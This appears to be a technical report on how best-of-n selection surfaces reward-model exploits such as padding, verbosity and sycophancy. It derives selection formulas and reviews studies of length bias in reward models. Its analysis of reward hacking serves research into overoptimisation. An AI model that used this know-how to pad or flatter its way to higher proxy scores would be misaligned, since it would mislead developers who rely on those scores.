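# Reward-model exploits found by sampling and selection, without gradients

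## Reward models, best-of-n selection and what counts as an exploit

A reward model takes a prompt and a language model's answer and returns one number, an estimate of how good the answer is. Developers train reward models because the qualities people want from a chatbot, such as helpfulness, clarity and tact, cannot be scored with a formula or an answer key, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers can use the score to train the language model further, so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. Or they can leave the language model unchanged, sample several answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n sampling. In both cases, an answer may score highly because it is good or because the reward model gives too much credit for features such as its length or confident tone.

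The score a reward model gives an answer is the *proxy score*. Developers want it to measure *true quality*, which researchers can only estimate by asking people, checking answers against a known solution, or using a second, larger reward model in place of people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the last method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models trained on those labels served as the proxies. This makes true quality easy to estimate at every step of an experiment, but flaws that the gold model shares with its proxies go undetected.

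### Fitting a score to comparisons

The training data for a reward model are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a mark on the one that the judge preferred. The usual way to turn such marks into scores is the Bradley-Terry rule, a statistical model from 1952, which ties the probability of a preference to the difference between two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

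Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. In the standard construction, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers attach a small layer to a language model to turn its internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. They then adjust the weights to make the choices in the data as probable as possible under the rule. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability above, with the preferred answer as A, so it shrinks as the preferred answer's lead grows.

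The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states the consequence as a proposition: adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, even if the constant differs between prompts. A score of 3 for a poem therefore can't be compared with a score of 3 for a proof.

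Best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, so it depends on the correlation between a trait and the score within each prompt. Anyone looking for a reward model's errors can miss this correlation by pooling answers across prompts. If hard questions draw long answers and low scores, for example, length and score may look unrelated or even opposed in the pooled data, although the longer answer wins on every prompt. The same problem can arise when repairing a reward model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Bias After Another* that corrections for length typically target a statistic pooled over prompts, and need not carry over to best-of-n.

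A comparison also doesn't record the judge's reasons, so a reward model can learn to reward a trait that merely accompanies good answers. Suppose the judge chose the longer answer in 60 of every 100 pairs, each time for the extra facts in it. A reward model whose only input was length would fit these data best by scoring the longer answer 0.41 higher, which corresponds to a 60% chance of being chosen. A real reward model also detects some of the facts, so it relies less on length. But it detects them imperfectly, and wherever length still helps predict the choice, rewarding length lowers the loss.

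Sometimes the fault lies in the raters' judgments rather than in how well the reward model fits them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the case of raters who favour answers that agree with the user. A reward model that accurately predicts those raters' choices also favours agreement, and later optimisation amplifies this existing bias.

### Best-of-n on one prompt

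Best-of-n selection draws n answers to a prompt from the *reference model*, which is the language model before any optimisation against the reward model. It then scores each answer with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score.

Here is an invented case with n = 4 and the prompt "Why does ice float on water?"

| Answer | Content | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Two sentences: water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the liquid around it | 1.6 |
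| B | The same two sentences, with a restatement of the question before them and a summary after them that repeats them | 2.1 |
| C | One sentence: ice floats because cold things rise | −0.8 |
| D | One sentence: ice is lighter than water | 0.3 |

Best-of-4 returns B. B's score is 0.5 higher than A's, so under the Bradley-Terry rule the reward model predicts that a judge would prefer B to A 62% of the time. But B scored higher because of padding, which adds no information and makes the answer take longer to read. If the reference model had not produced B, the same procedure would have usefully selected A over a wrong answer and a thin one.

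Measured by the reward model's own scores, selection works well but soon has little left to gain. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the best of n samples beats a fresh single sample at most n/(n+1) of the time when the same reward model scores both. This limit is 80% at n = 4 and 98% at n = 64. Intuitively, all n + 1 answers come from the same source and are equally likely to be the best, and the winner was chosen from n of them. These win rates measure only the proxy score, so they will be the same whether or not the reward model overrates padding.

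Best-of-n requires only samples from the reference model and black-box access to the reward model's scores, as Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. It doesn't need the reward model's weights or its gradients, the derivatives that show how a small change to the input would change the score. Any search that works without them is a *black-box search*, and best-of-n is the simplest kind.

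Policy-gradient training also uses the reward model's scores, but it changes the language model's weights. The language model answers, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO or GRPO adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Lambert stresses that best-of-n is a sampling technique that leaves the underlying model unchanged, so it can only choose among answers the reference model already gives. If that model pads one answer in four, best-of-4 will often have a padded answer to choose, but if it writes in rhyme once in a million answers, best-of-64 will practically never return a rhyme, however high the reward model would score one. In training, each update starts from the result of the last, so a habit that was rare at first can become common and then more extreme. Gao and colleagues draw the same contrast when they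 describe best-of-n as a very local search around the initial model.

The restriction affects which exploits selection can find. Lambert says too much optimisation can produce both verbose, confident-sounding answers and strings of rare tokens that score well because of a quirk in the reward model. An ordinary chatbot often writes verbose answers but rarely writes strings of rare tokens, so a person who samples and selects will mostly find exploits in fluent prose.

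### Exploits, merits and overoptimisation

An *exploit* is a trait of answers that raises the proxy score by more than it raises true quality. This comparison needs a common scale, which is often missing, so the cleanest tests hold quality fixed and measure the change in score.

Length shows why the definition has to compare the two. A correlation between length and score is not enough to establish an exploit. In answer B above, the extra length is an exploit, but when a prompt asks for every step of a proof, a longer answer may score higher because it contains the steps, as the developers wanted. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites findings that fit both descriptions: scores rise with length when the additional words carry real information, but the relation flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

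Fein and colleagues built a test that separates merit from exploit. For school-level maths problems, they collected a correct answer of ordinary length (171 words on average), a wrong answer of similar length (184 words), and a version of the correct answer that a language model had lengthened to 477 words on average. A sound reward model should rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not it has been lengthened. All five reward models failed to do this. An older one gave the lengthened answers higher scores. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to discourage verbosity, gave them lower scores, so a short wrong answer could beat a long correct one. Brevity is the exploit for those reward models, so the name of an error is not a reliable guide to its direction.

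It can also be hard to tell which trait raised the score, because traits tend to occur together. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports earlier work in which a language model optimised to exploit only length or only flattery also showed more of the other.

An exploit does not by itself make the chosen answers worse. Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-n to an auction, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item and pays too much, a problem called the winner's curse. Likewise, the highest-scoring answer is the one the reward model is most likely to have overrated, though it may still be good. Gao and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise and both follow a normal distribution. If quality and noise have equal variance, on average half of any gain in proxy score is a gain in true quality, so true quality keeps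 rising with the score.

*Overoptimisation* is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while true quality falls. Well-behaved noise of that kind cannot cause this. Gao and colleagues observed such falls, so they conclude that either the noise was of a different kind or something else was also involved. In the ice example, the padding in B takes a reader a few extra seconds. If the highest-scoring of 1,000 samples buried the same explanation under ten paragraphs, it would be worse than the plain answer A.

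Overoptimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. Lambert explains that an overoptimised model has really improved at getting a high proxy score, but that score was never quite the right measure.

### Distance from the reference model

For best-of-n, the number n says how hard the search was. Training has no n, so researchers use a measure that applies to both methods: the *KL divergence* (Kullback-Leibler divergence) from the reference model. Take an answer that the optimised procedure gives. Work out how many times more probable it is under that procedure than under the reference model, take the logarithm, and average over all the answers that the procedure gives:

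$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right]$$

where p is the distribution of the reference model's answers and q that of the optimised ones. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Zero means that nothing has changed, and a value of 1 arises, for instance, when every answer the procedure gives has become about 2.7 times as probable as before. Researchers like to keep the figure low because, as Beirami and colleagues note, a small divergence implies that the model has largely kept its other abilities.

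For best-of-n the standard formula takes only a few lines to derive. Rank all possible answers to a prompt by score and give each a position u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of n samples lands at position u with density $n u^{n-1}$, which is also the factor by which selection has multiplied the probability of the answers there. Among winners the average of log u is −1/n, so the average logarithm of the factor comes to

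$$\log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 0.64 nats at n = 4, 1.84 at n = 16, 3.17 at n = 64 and 5.91 at n = 1,000. Each doubling of n adds less than 0.7 nats. Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000 samples per prompt and reached about 10 nats.

In general, the formula is only an upper bound, though much of the literature treats it as exact. Beirami and colleagues prove that the bound holds for every prompt and every n. The derivation above treats the answers as a continuum in which the same answer never comes up twice, but real answers do repeat. Their counterexample is a model with two possible answers, each with probability one half. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only if all n samples are the worse one, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. They also found the formula loose at around 20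 samples for the prompt "What is the capital of France?"

The error is usually small for long answers. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, which is less than 0.01 nats when δ is one in a million and n = 64. The formula can only overstate the distance, so published curves that rely on it, if anything, understate how efficient best-of-n is per nat.

This leaves two questions about a search that uses only scores and returns only fluent answers: which exploits it finds, and how quickly it finds them compared with policy-gradient training against the same reward model. The answer to the second depends on how we measure speed. We could use the number of samples, the distance from the reference model (which Gao and colleagues consider inadequate for comparing the two methods), or the total compute. Best-of-n has to generate n samples for every new prompt,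 while training uses most of its compute once.

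## How selection brings out a rewarded trait

If the reference model pads one answer in four and the reward model overrates padding, more than a quarter of best-of-n winners will usually be padded. Shapira and colleagues prove an exact formula for the size of this increase. The formula holds for any trait with a bounded numerical score, any reward model and any n.

### An exact formula for the change

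Fix a prompt, and let g(y) be the amount of the trait in an answer y. This can be a word count, or simply 1 or 0 for a trait that an answer either has or lacks. Let U(y) be the answer's *reward quantile*, the fraction of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher than y. An answer with U = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of what the reference model would write. Then

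$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}n}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g] = n \,\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\!\left(g,\; U^{\,n-1}\right)$$

The left side is the trait's average among winners minus its average among ordinary answers. The covariance on the right is the average of the product g · U^(n−1) minus the product of the averages of g and U^(n−1), all taken over ordinary answers. It is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to have a higher U^(n−1).

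The proof starts, like the derivation of the KL formula, from the fact that selection multiplies an answer's original probability by nU^(n−1). These multipliers average 1 over the reference model's answers, because the winners' probabilities add up to 1. The average trait among winners is therefore the average of g times the multiplier, and subtracting the original average of g leaves n times the covariance of g and U^(n−1). This assumes that answers never tie for the top score, which is a bad assumption for a judge who gives whole marks from 1 to 10, but a fairly safe one for a reward model that gives long decimals to long answers.

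Best-of-n uses only the ranks of the scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that any rescaling that keeps the order of the scores leaves the result unchanged. An answer wins whether it leads by 0.01 or by 5. A tiny bonus for bold text will therefore rarely change the winner on a hard question, where answers differ by several points, but it may decide the winner on an easy question that every sample answers equally well.

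The trait also has to vary between answers. If a share p of the answers has an all-or-nothing trait, the covariance equals p(1−p) times the difference in average U^(n−1) between answers with the trait and answers without it. The covariance is zero when p is 0 or 1, so selection can't change how often bullet points appear if the model never writes them or always does.

### Why the top of the score distribution takes over

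At n = 2 the formula contains U itself, so every step up the ranking counts equally. For an all-or-nothing trait, the trait's share changes by 2p(1−p)(θ − ½), where θ is the chance that a random answer with the trait outscores a random answer without it. If half of the answers have the trait and θ is 60%, best-of-2 raises the share from 50% to 55%. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) gives the same condition for correctness: a second sample helps exactly when correct answers outscore incorrect ones more than half the time.

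With more samples, only the very top of the ranking still matters. Here is the multiplier nU^(n−1) at n = 64:

| Answer's position in the ranking | Change in its probability under best-of-64 |
|---|---|
| Median | practically eliminated |
| 90th percentile | 12 times less likely |
| 99th percentile | 34 times more likely |
| Very top | 64 times more likely |

Best-of-64 sampling is less likely than plain sampling to return even an answer at the 90th percentile of the reward model's ranking. Gui and colleagues note that about half of the winners at n = 64 come from the top 1%.

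A trait can have a higher average score and still become rarer under selection. Shapira and colleagues construct an example for training that can be adapted to best-of-n. Suppose half of all answers have the trait and score 1. Another 49% lack it and score 0, and the remaining 1% lack it and score 10. Answers with the trait then average 1, and the others average 0.2. The highest-scoring of n samples has the trait if at least one sample has it and none scores 10, which has probability 0.99^n − 0.49^n. That is 50% at n = 1, 90% at n = 4 and 92% at n = 8, but 53% at n = 64 and 8% at n = 256. Anyone who compared average scores, or stopped at eight samples, would conclude that the reward model favours the trait, although selection from hundreds of samples would nearly eliminate it.

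The evidence is mixed on how often real reward models behave like this. When Shapira and colleagues tested flattery, the average gap predicted the direction in which best-of-n moved. But Yano and colleagues found conditions that could produce a reversal when they used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a generating model. Correct answers had higher average scores, while incorrect answers often had more variable ones. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the highest of n scores lies roughly σ√(2 log n) above the mean, so the group with the wider spread eventually supplies the top score even if its mean is lower. When that group is the incorrect answers, best-of-n selects against them at small n but favors them once n is large enough.

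A theorem from Gui and colleagues limits how the winner's average amount of a trait can change as n grows. The limit depends on the curve of the trait's average amount against the reward quantile U. If the curve rises all the way, the winner's average rises with every added sample. If the curve has a single peak, the winner's average has at most one peak. In general, the winner's average can have fewer turns than the curve but never more. They state the theorem for true quality, but the proof uses only the shape of the curve, so it applies equally to length or flattery.

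The change in the average from n samples to n + 1 depends mainly on the curve's slope near the quantile 1 − 1/n, which is about 98.4% for n = 64. A test with 16 answers per prompt therefore gives almost no information about the top 1% of the ranking, and Gui and colleagues advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of answers in the pool.

### A trait that always wins

Suppose that 1% of the reference model's answers contain some phrase, and that the reward model scores all of these above every answer without it. Best-of-n then returns the phrase whenever at least one of the n samples contains it. Each sample lacks it with probability 1 − p, so the chance is 1 − (1−p)^n. The exact formula agrees. Answers with the phrase fill the top share p of the ranking, and adding up the multiplier over that stretch gives

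$$\int_{1-p}^{1} n\,u^{\,n-1}\,du = 1-(1-p)^n$$

| Share of answers with the trait | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 256 | Samples for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% | about 100% | 7 |
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% | 92% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% | 6% | 23% | 693 |
| One in a million | 0.0004% | 0.002% | 0.006% | 0.03% | about 700,000 |

For small p the chance is close to 1 − e^(−np), so it depends on the product of n and p. Reaching a 50% chance takes about 0.69/p samples (0.69 is approximately ln 2). Research on repeated sampling, cited by Yano and colleagues, uses the same expression for the chance that n attempts at a problem include at least one correct answer, so an exploit and a correct answer with the same p are equally likely to appear in n samples.

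These figures are upper limits, because the winning answer can have the trait only if at least one sample has it. If the phrase occurs in 1% of answers, best-of-64 can return it at most 47% of the time, however much the reward model overrates it. Most exploits fall below the limit because an answer with the trait sometimes loses to a better answer without it.

The share p is defined for a single prompt, so an average over many prompts can mislead. Suppose the phrase occurs in half the answers to 2% of the prompts and in no answers to the rest, which makes 1% of answers overall. Best-of-16 will return it on practically all of those 2% of prompts, so its overall share rises to about 2%, the most it can reach. If the same 1% were spread evenly over all prompts, best-of-16 would raise it to 15%.

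### A trait that comes in degrees

Length, politeness and confidence vary by degrees, and a different calculation suits them. Let r be the within-prompt correlation between the trait and the score, and suppose that the two are jointly normal. An answer whose score is s standard deviations above the mean then has, on average, r × s standard deviations more of the trait than usual. The winner's score is the highest of n draws from a normal distribution, so

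$$\text{average shift in the trait} = r \times m_n \text{ standard deviations}$$

where m_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. It is 1.03 at n = 4, 1.77 at n = 16, 2.34 at n = 64 and 3.24 at n = 1,000.

In an invented example, answers to a prompt average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, and r is 0.4. The average winner is about 21 words longer than usual at n = 4, 35 words longer at n = 16 and 47 words longer at n = 64. Almost half of the shift at n = 64 is therefore present at n = 4. After that, the shift grows only roughly in proportion to the square root of log n, and doubling the shift reached at n = 16 takes close to 3,000 samples.

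The shift is an average over many selections, and single winners vary a lot. In the same example, about one winner in six at n = 64 is still shorter than the average unselected answer. With a weak correlation of 0.1, the shift at n = 16 is 0.18 standard deviations, and it takes about 130 prompts for the shift to reach twice its standard error. So someone who reads only a handful of examples can miss a weak preference at n = 16.

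A trait's correlation with the score is a poor guide to how often selection picks it when the trait is rare. If scores are normal, the phrase that occurs in 1% of answers and always wins has a correlation of only 0.27 with the score, because the other 99% of answers still differ widely in score. With that correlation, the rule for graded traits predicts that 7% of winners at n = 64 will contain the phrase, but 47% do. Ranking suspected exploits by correlation would put this phrase below a moderate preference for longer answers, even though it appears in nearly every winner at n = 256.

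### Coverage: what the reference model almost never writes

Selection can multiply an answer's probability by at most n, since U can't exceed 1. A few samples are enough to bring out common traits such as length, layout or tone, but not strings of rare tokens. If the reference model gives each token in a ten-token string a probability of one in a thousand, the string has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, and it takes about 7 × 10²⁹ samples to have an even chance of seeing it.

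*Coverage* is the technical term for how well a model's ordinary output includes some set of answers. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove how coverage of good answers limits selection. They imagine someone who samples n answers, sees each one's proxy score and its probability under the reference model, and must return one answer. They compare that answer's true quality with that of a target distribution of high-quality answers. The *uniform coverage coefficient*, C∞, is the largest factor by which any answer is more probable under the target than under the reference model. If the target is the reference model restricted to its own good answers, and these make up a share p of its output, then the factor is 1/p for every good answer.

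When n is at least C∞, they bound how far the true quality of best-of-n can fall short of the target:

$$\text{shortfall} \;\lesssim\; R_{\max}\, e^{-n/C_\infty} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Here R_max is the top of the quality scale, ε² is the reward model's mean squared error over the reference model's ordinary answers, and ≲ leaves out a constant factor. With C∞ = 1/p, the exponential term becomes e^(−np), which is approximately the chance that none of the n samples was good. This term shrinks as n grows, but the square-root term grows because a larger sample includes more answers that the reward model might overrate.

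A single answer that the target gives often and the reference model almost never gives can make C∞ enormous. Huang and colleagues therefore also use a milder coefficient, C, which averages the same ratio over the target's answers. With C, a term that falls only about as fast as C/n replaces the exponential. Even with the best choice of n, the guarantee then allows a shortfall of order ε^(2/3), and they show that best-of-n can't do better in general. For ε = 0.01, leaving out constants, that is about 0.05, whereas a more cautious selection rule they propose reaches 0.01.

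They also prove that for any selection method, no matter how many samples it draws, there is some case in which the shortfall is at least ¼√(Cε²). Extra computation therefore doesn't guarantee finding good answers when they are rare and the reward model is imperfect.

These theorems are about missing good answers, but their error term also bears on this report's question, which is about finding bad ones. Suppose the reward model overrates an exploit by Δ points, the exploit occurs in a share p of answers, and the reward model is otherwise perfect. Then ε² is pΔ², and the square root becomes Δ√(np), which reaches the full size of the error only when n is about 1/p. If the exploit occurs once in a million answers and earns 5 extra points, the mean squared error is 0.000025. An error that small would go unnoticed in a test on ordinary answers, and best-of-64 would almost never return the exploit.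 The worst cases that Huang and colleagues construct also have large errors on improbable answers, which surface only when n is large.

Gui and colleagues derive the same threshold from the ranking. If true quality changes only within the top share δ of the ranking, the average result of best-of-n changes by at most 1 − (1−δ)^n times the width of the quality scale. This factor is the formula for the chance that an always-winning trait wins, with δ in place of p. A flaw in the top 0.1% of the ranking can therefore shift a best-of-16 result by no more than 1.6% of the scale, but a best-of-1,000 result by up to 63%. A developer who finds no exploits at n = 16 has learned about the traits that the reference model produces often, but very little about the reward model's other errors.

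### Temperature and the prompt change p

For a given language model, the share p varies with how people sample from the model and what they ask it.

A language model writes by choosing one token at a time from a list of probabilities. The *temperature* T adjusts these before each choice by raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. Suppose a trait depends on one choice between two openings, which the model normally picks 99% and 1% of the time. If the reward model always ranks the rare opening higher, temperature has a large effect on how many samples selection needs:

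| Temperature | Share of answers with the rare opening | Samples for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% | about 6,800 |
| 1 | 1% | 69 |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 15 |

At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so all n samples are identical and selection has no effect. For graded traits, a higher temperature usually increases the standard deviation across answers, so the same correlation with reward produces a larger shift in the number of words or exclamation marks.

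Raising the temperature helps only up to a point. Suppose each of the 300 tokens in an answer has a 0.1% chance of being nonsense at a temperature of 1. About 74% of answers then contain no nonsense. If we treat each choice as between one sensible token and one nonsensical token, a temperature of 1.5 raises the chance to about 1% per token, and only 5% of answers contain no nonsense. Most samples are then text that a reasonable reward model would score low, and any exploits among the rest may no longer be in fluent language.

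A prompt can change p, the share of answers with the trait, much more than temperature can. An instruction such as "answer in bullet points" may raise it from 1% to nearly 100%. Selection then adds little, because p(1−p) is again close to zero. A better way to test whether the reward model favours bullet points is to generate half of the answers with the instruction and half without, then score all of them against the original prompt. If the reward model's input includes the instruction, it may score bullet points higher for following it, which would not be an exploit.

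Shapira and colleagues used this approach to study agreement with a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 128 answers to the same user message. A hidden instruction told the model to support the user in 64 of them and to put factual accuracy first in the other 64. Ordinary sampling might have produced too few answers of one kind to compare. They acknowledge that the instructions may also change how assertive or encouraging the answers sound, so part of a gap in scores may come from style rather than agreement.

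## Length

Almost any two samples from a language model differ in length, so best-of-n always has some variation in length to select on. Length is also easy to measure, and researchers have studied it for longer than any other exploit.

### Preference training in 2023

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced most of the growth in answer length during preference training to the reward models. Researchers had noticed this growth in the first experiments but mostly blamed the training algorithm. Singhal's team built one reward model for each of three datasets: WebGPT (human ratings of answers to general questions), Stack (upvotes from technical forums) and RLCD (synthetic dialogues). They then used PPO to train Llama-7B against each reward model. Their numbers are now dated because Llama-7B is a small language model from early 2023.

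| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the gain in proxy score not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Within-prompt correlation of length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens in the longest of 8 samples | 141 | 249 | 117 |

For the third row, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much scores rose within each bin. On WebGPT, answers of a given length scored barely higher after training than before, so nearly all of the gain came from writing longer answers. They suspect that the share of the gain not due to length is higher on Stack because answers there were already close to the length limit.

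A within-prompt correlation of 0.72 means that length alone accounts for about half of the variance in scores among answers to the same question. The correlations and the last row together give a rough estimate of how much best-of-8 would have increased length. Under the formula for graded traits, selecting by score shifts length by r times as much as selecting the longest answer. The selected answers would be about 30 tokens longer than usual on WebGPT, 25 on Stack and 39 on RLCD, compared with increases of 130, 54 and 35 tokens under PPO.

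The preference data favoured length much less strongly than the reward models did. A rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with 56% of the choices in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. Singhal and colleagues tracked each training pair over several passes through the data and found that, for most pairs, the reward models never learned to separate the two answers. When the models did predict a clear winner, it was usually the longer answer, and nearly all of their confident mistakes also favoured the longer answer. A few easy pairs in which the longer answer was better may therefore have disproportionately influenced the scores.

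"A Long Way to Go" also replaced the reward model in PPO with a formula that scored answers only by how close their token count was to a target. Simulated annotators, which were language models prompted to choose between two answers, preferred the resulting model's answers to the original model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. PPO with the learned reward models achieved 58%, 58% and 63%, so by this measure they were little better overall than the length formula.

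Picking the longest of eight samples worked less well, with win rates of 48%, 57% and 52%. On WebGPT, those answers were longer than the ones from length-only training (141 tokens against 118) but still did worse, so the annotators were not judging by length alone. Selection can't change how the model writes, but PPO training can. Singhal and colleagues suggest that PPO's penalty for moving away from the original model discouraged repetition, so the model lengthened its answers by adding description.

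### Five reward models and a padding test

Fein and colleagues looked for the same bias in five widely used reward models. Three come from the developer Skywork, which trained them in the same way but started from different language models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-0.6B (the last figure is the size in billions of parameters). The fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI, also builds on Llama-3.1-8B. The fifth is an older model that the open-source project OpenAssistant built on the language model DeBERTa and released in 2023. Skywork-Llama-8B ranked first at the time on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model scores good answers above bad ones.

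The padding test uses grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and Fein and colleagues kept one correct and one wrong attempt at each. The same model then padded the correct attempt from an average of 171 words to 477. The last two columns below give the percentage of problems on which the correct answer outscored the wrong one.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 accuracy | Concise correct answer wins | Padded correct answer wins |
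|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26% | 50% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 70% | 79% | 68% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85% | 85% | 71% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 80% | 81% | 56% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89% | 75% | 68% |

DeBERTa's 84% reflects a bias toward longer answers, not mathematical skill. The model performs at chance when the two answers are of similar length, and it scores the longer one higher when the correct answer is padded. The AllenAI model has the opposite bias. It scores a wrong answer above a concise correct one on 19% of problems, and above a padded correct one on 44%.

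The curated training data may well explain the reversal, as Fein and colleagues believe. The test can't confirm this, because the newer models also differ from DeBERTa in size, architecture and almost everything else. A direct test would train the same reward model with and without the curation.

Scoring padded answers somewhat lower is also not an error, as long as they still score above wrong ones. A child who wants help with a sum is better off with 171 words than with 477. The comparison is also valid only if the rewrites are sound, and an 8-billion-parameter model that triples the length of a solution may muddle some of the steps.

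### Why a pooled correlation misleads

Across all answers in RewardBench 2, the correlation between length and DeBERTa's score is 0.61, which suggests that best-of-n would quickly produce very long answers. But best-of-n selects among answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within each prompt is the one that matters. To measure it, Fein and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, and 807 problems from GSM8K.

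| Reward model | Pooled, RewardBench 2 | Within prompts, AlpacaEval | Within prompts, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Some of the gap between the first column and the others comes from differences in prompts, answers and type of correlation (the first column uses ranks, the others raw values). Fein and colleagues removed most of these differences by computing the pooled and within-prompt correlations on the same AlpacaEval answers. The absolute value of the pooled correlation averages 0.32 over the five reward models, compared with 0.10 for the within-prompt correlation.

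The two can differ this much because a pooled covariance has two parts. With L for length, R for the score and x for the prompt,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(L,R)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Cov}(L,R\mid x)\big]+\operatorname{Cov}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[L\mid x],\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid x]\big)$$

The first part is the average covariance of length and score among answers to the same prompt. The second part is positive if prompts that draw long answers also tend to have high scores, but it doesn't affect which of n samples wins. Preference data don't determine it because they don't fix each prompt's average score.

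In an invented example, answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 100 tokens in length and 1 point in score, with a correlation of 0.1 between the two. Across prompts, average length has a standard deviation of 200 tokens and average score a standard deviation of 1 point, with a correlation of 0.45. The covariance is then 10 within prompts and 90 between them. Dividing the total by the product of the overall standard deviations, about 224 tokens and 1.41 points, gives a pooled correlation of 0.32. Nine-tenths of that correlation comes from differences between prompts.

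The AllenAI model's pooled correlation is 0.37, which would lead a developer to expect longer winners, but its within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval prompts is negative, which implies slightly shorter ones.

Much of the drop from 0.72 in the 2023 results to around 0.1 may come from the prompts and the language model that wrote the answers, rather than from progress in reward modelling. DeBERTa dates from the same year as the reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained, but its within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval is only 0.17.

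### How much longer the winner gets

With a within-prompt correlation of 0.10, n = 64 and a spread of 100 tokens, the formula for graded traits gives an average shift of 0.10 × 2.34 × 100, or about 23 tokens. Whether the winner is longer or shorter depends on the sign of the correlation. The shift is about 10 tokens at n = 4 and 32 at n = 1,000. For the individual reward models on AlpacaEval, the same spread and n = 64 give:

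| Reward model | Predicted change in the winner's length |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 39 tokens longer |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31 tokens longer |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 21 tokens longer |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 15 tokens longer |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 14 tokens shorter |

On maths problems, the prediction for DeBERTa rises to 70 tokens, while for the other four it is at most 7 tokens in either direction.

These estimates could be wrong for two reasons. The formula assumes that length and score are related in the same way at every score, but at n = 64 only the top few percent of the ranking matter. The correlations are also averages over hundreds of prompts. If a reward model gives higher scores to long answers on essay prompts and to short answers on factual questions, the two preferences can cancel out in the average, but selection still exploits both.

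The padding test can't fill this gap, because it covers lengths that best-of-n rarely reaches. On GSM8K, the AllenAI model loses 25 percentage points of accuracy when the correct answer is padded, yet its scores have a correlation of only 0.03 with length among ordinary samples. A language model whose solutions usually take about 170 words will rarely write a 477-word solution unless asked to. The AllenAI model's penalty for heavy padding is a real flaw, but selection from ordinary samples would rarely expose it.

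A direct measurement would plot the average length of the winner against n. A brief literature search found no such curve for a current reward model. It would be cheap to produce, because anyone who has already scored N answers to a prompt can work out the result for every smaller n without sampling again. If the answers are ranked from worst to best, the answer in place k is the best of n randomly chosen ones with probability

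$$\binom{k-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

Weighting each answer's length by this probability gives the expected length of the winner. With 64 answers to each of 512 prompts, as in the AlpacaEval test, and a spread of 100 tokens, the standard error at n = 64 would be around 4 tokens, which is small enough to detect a shift of 23 tokens.

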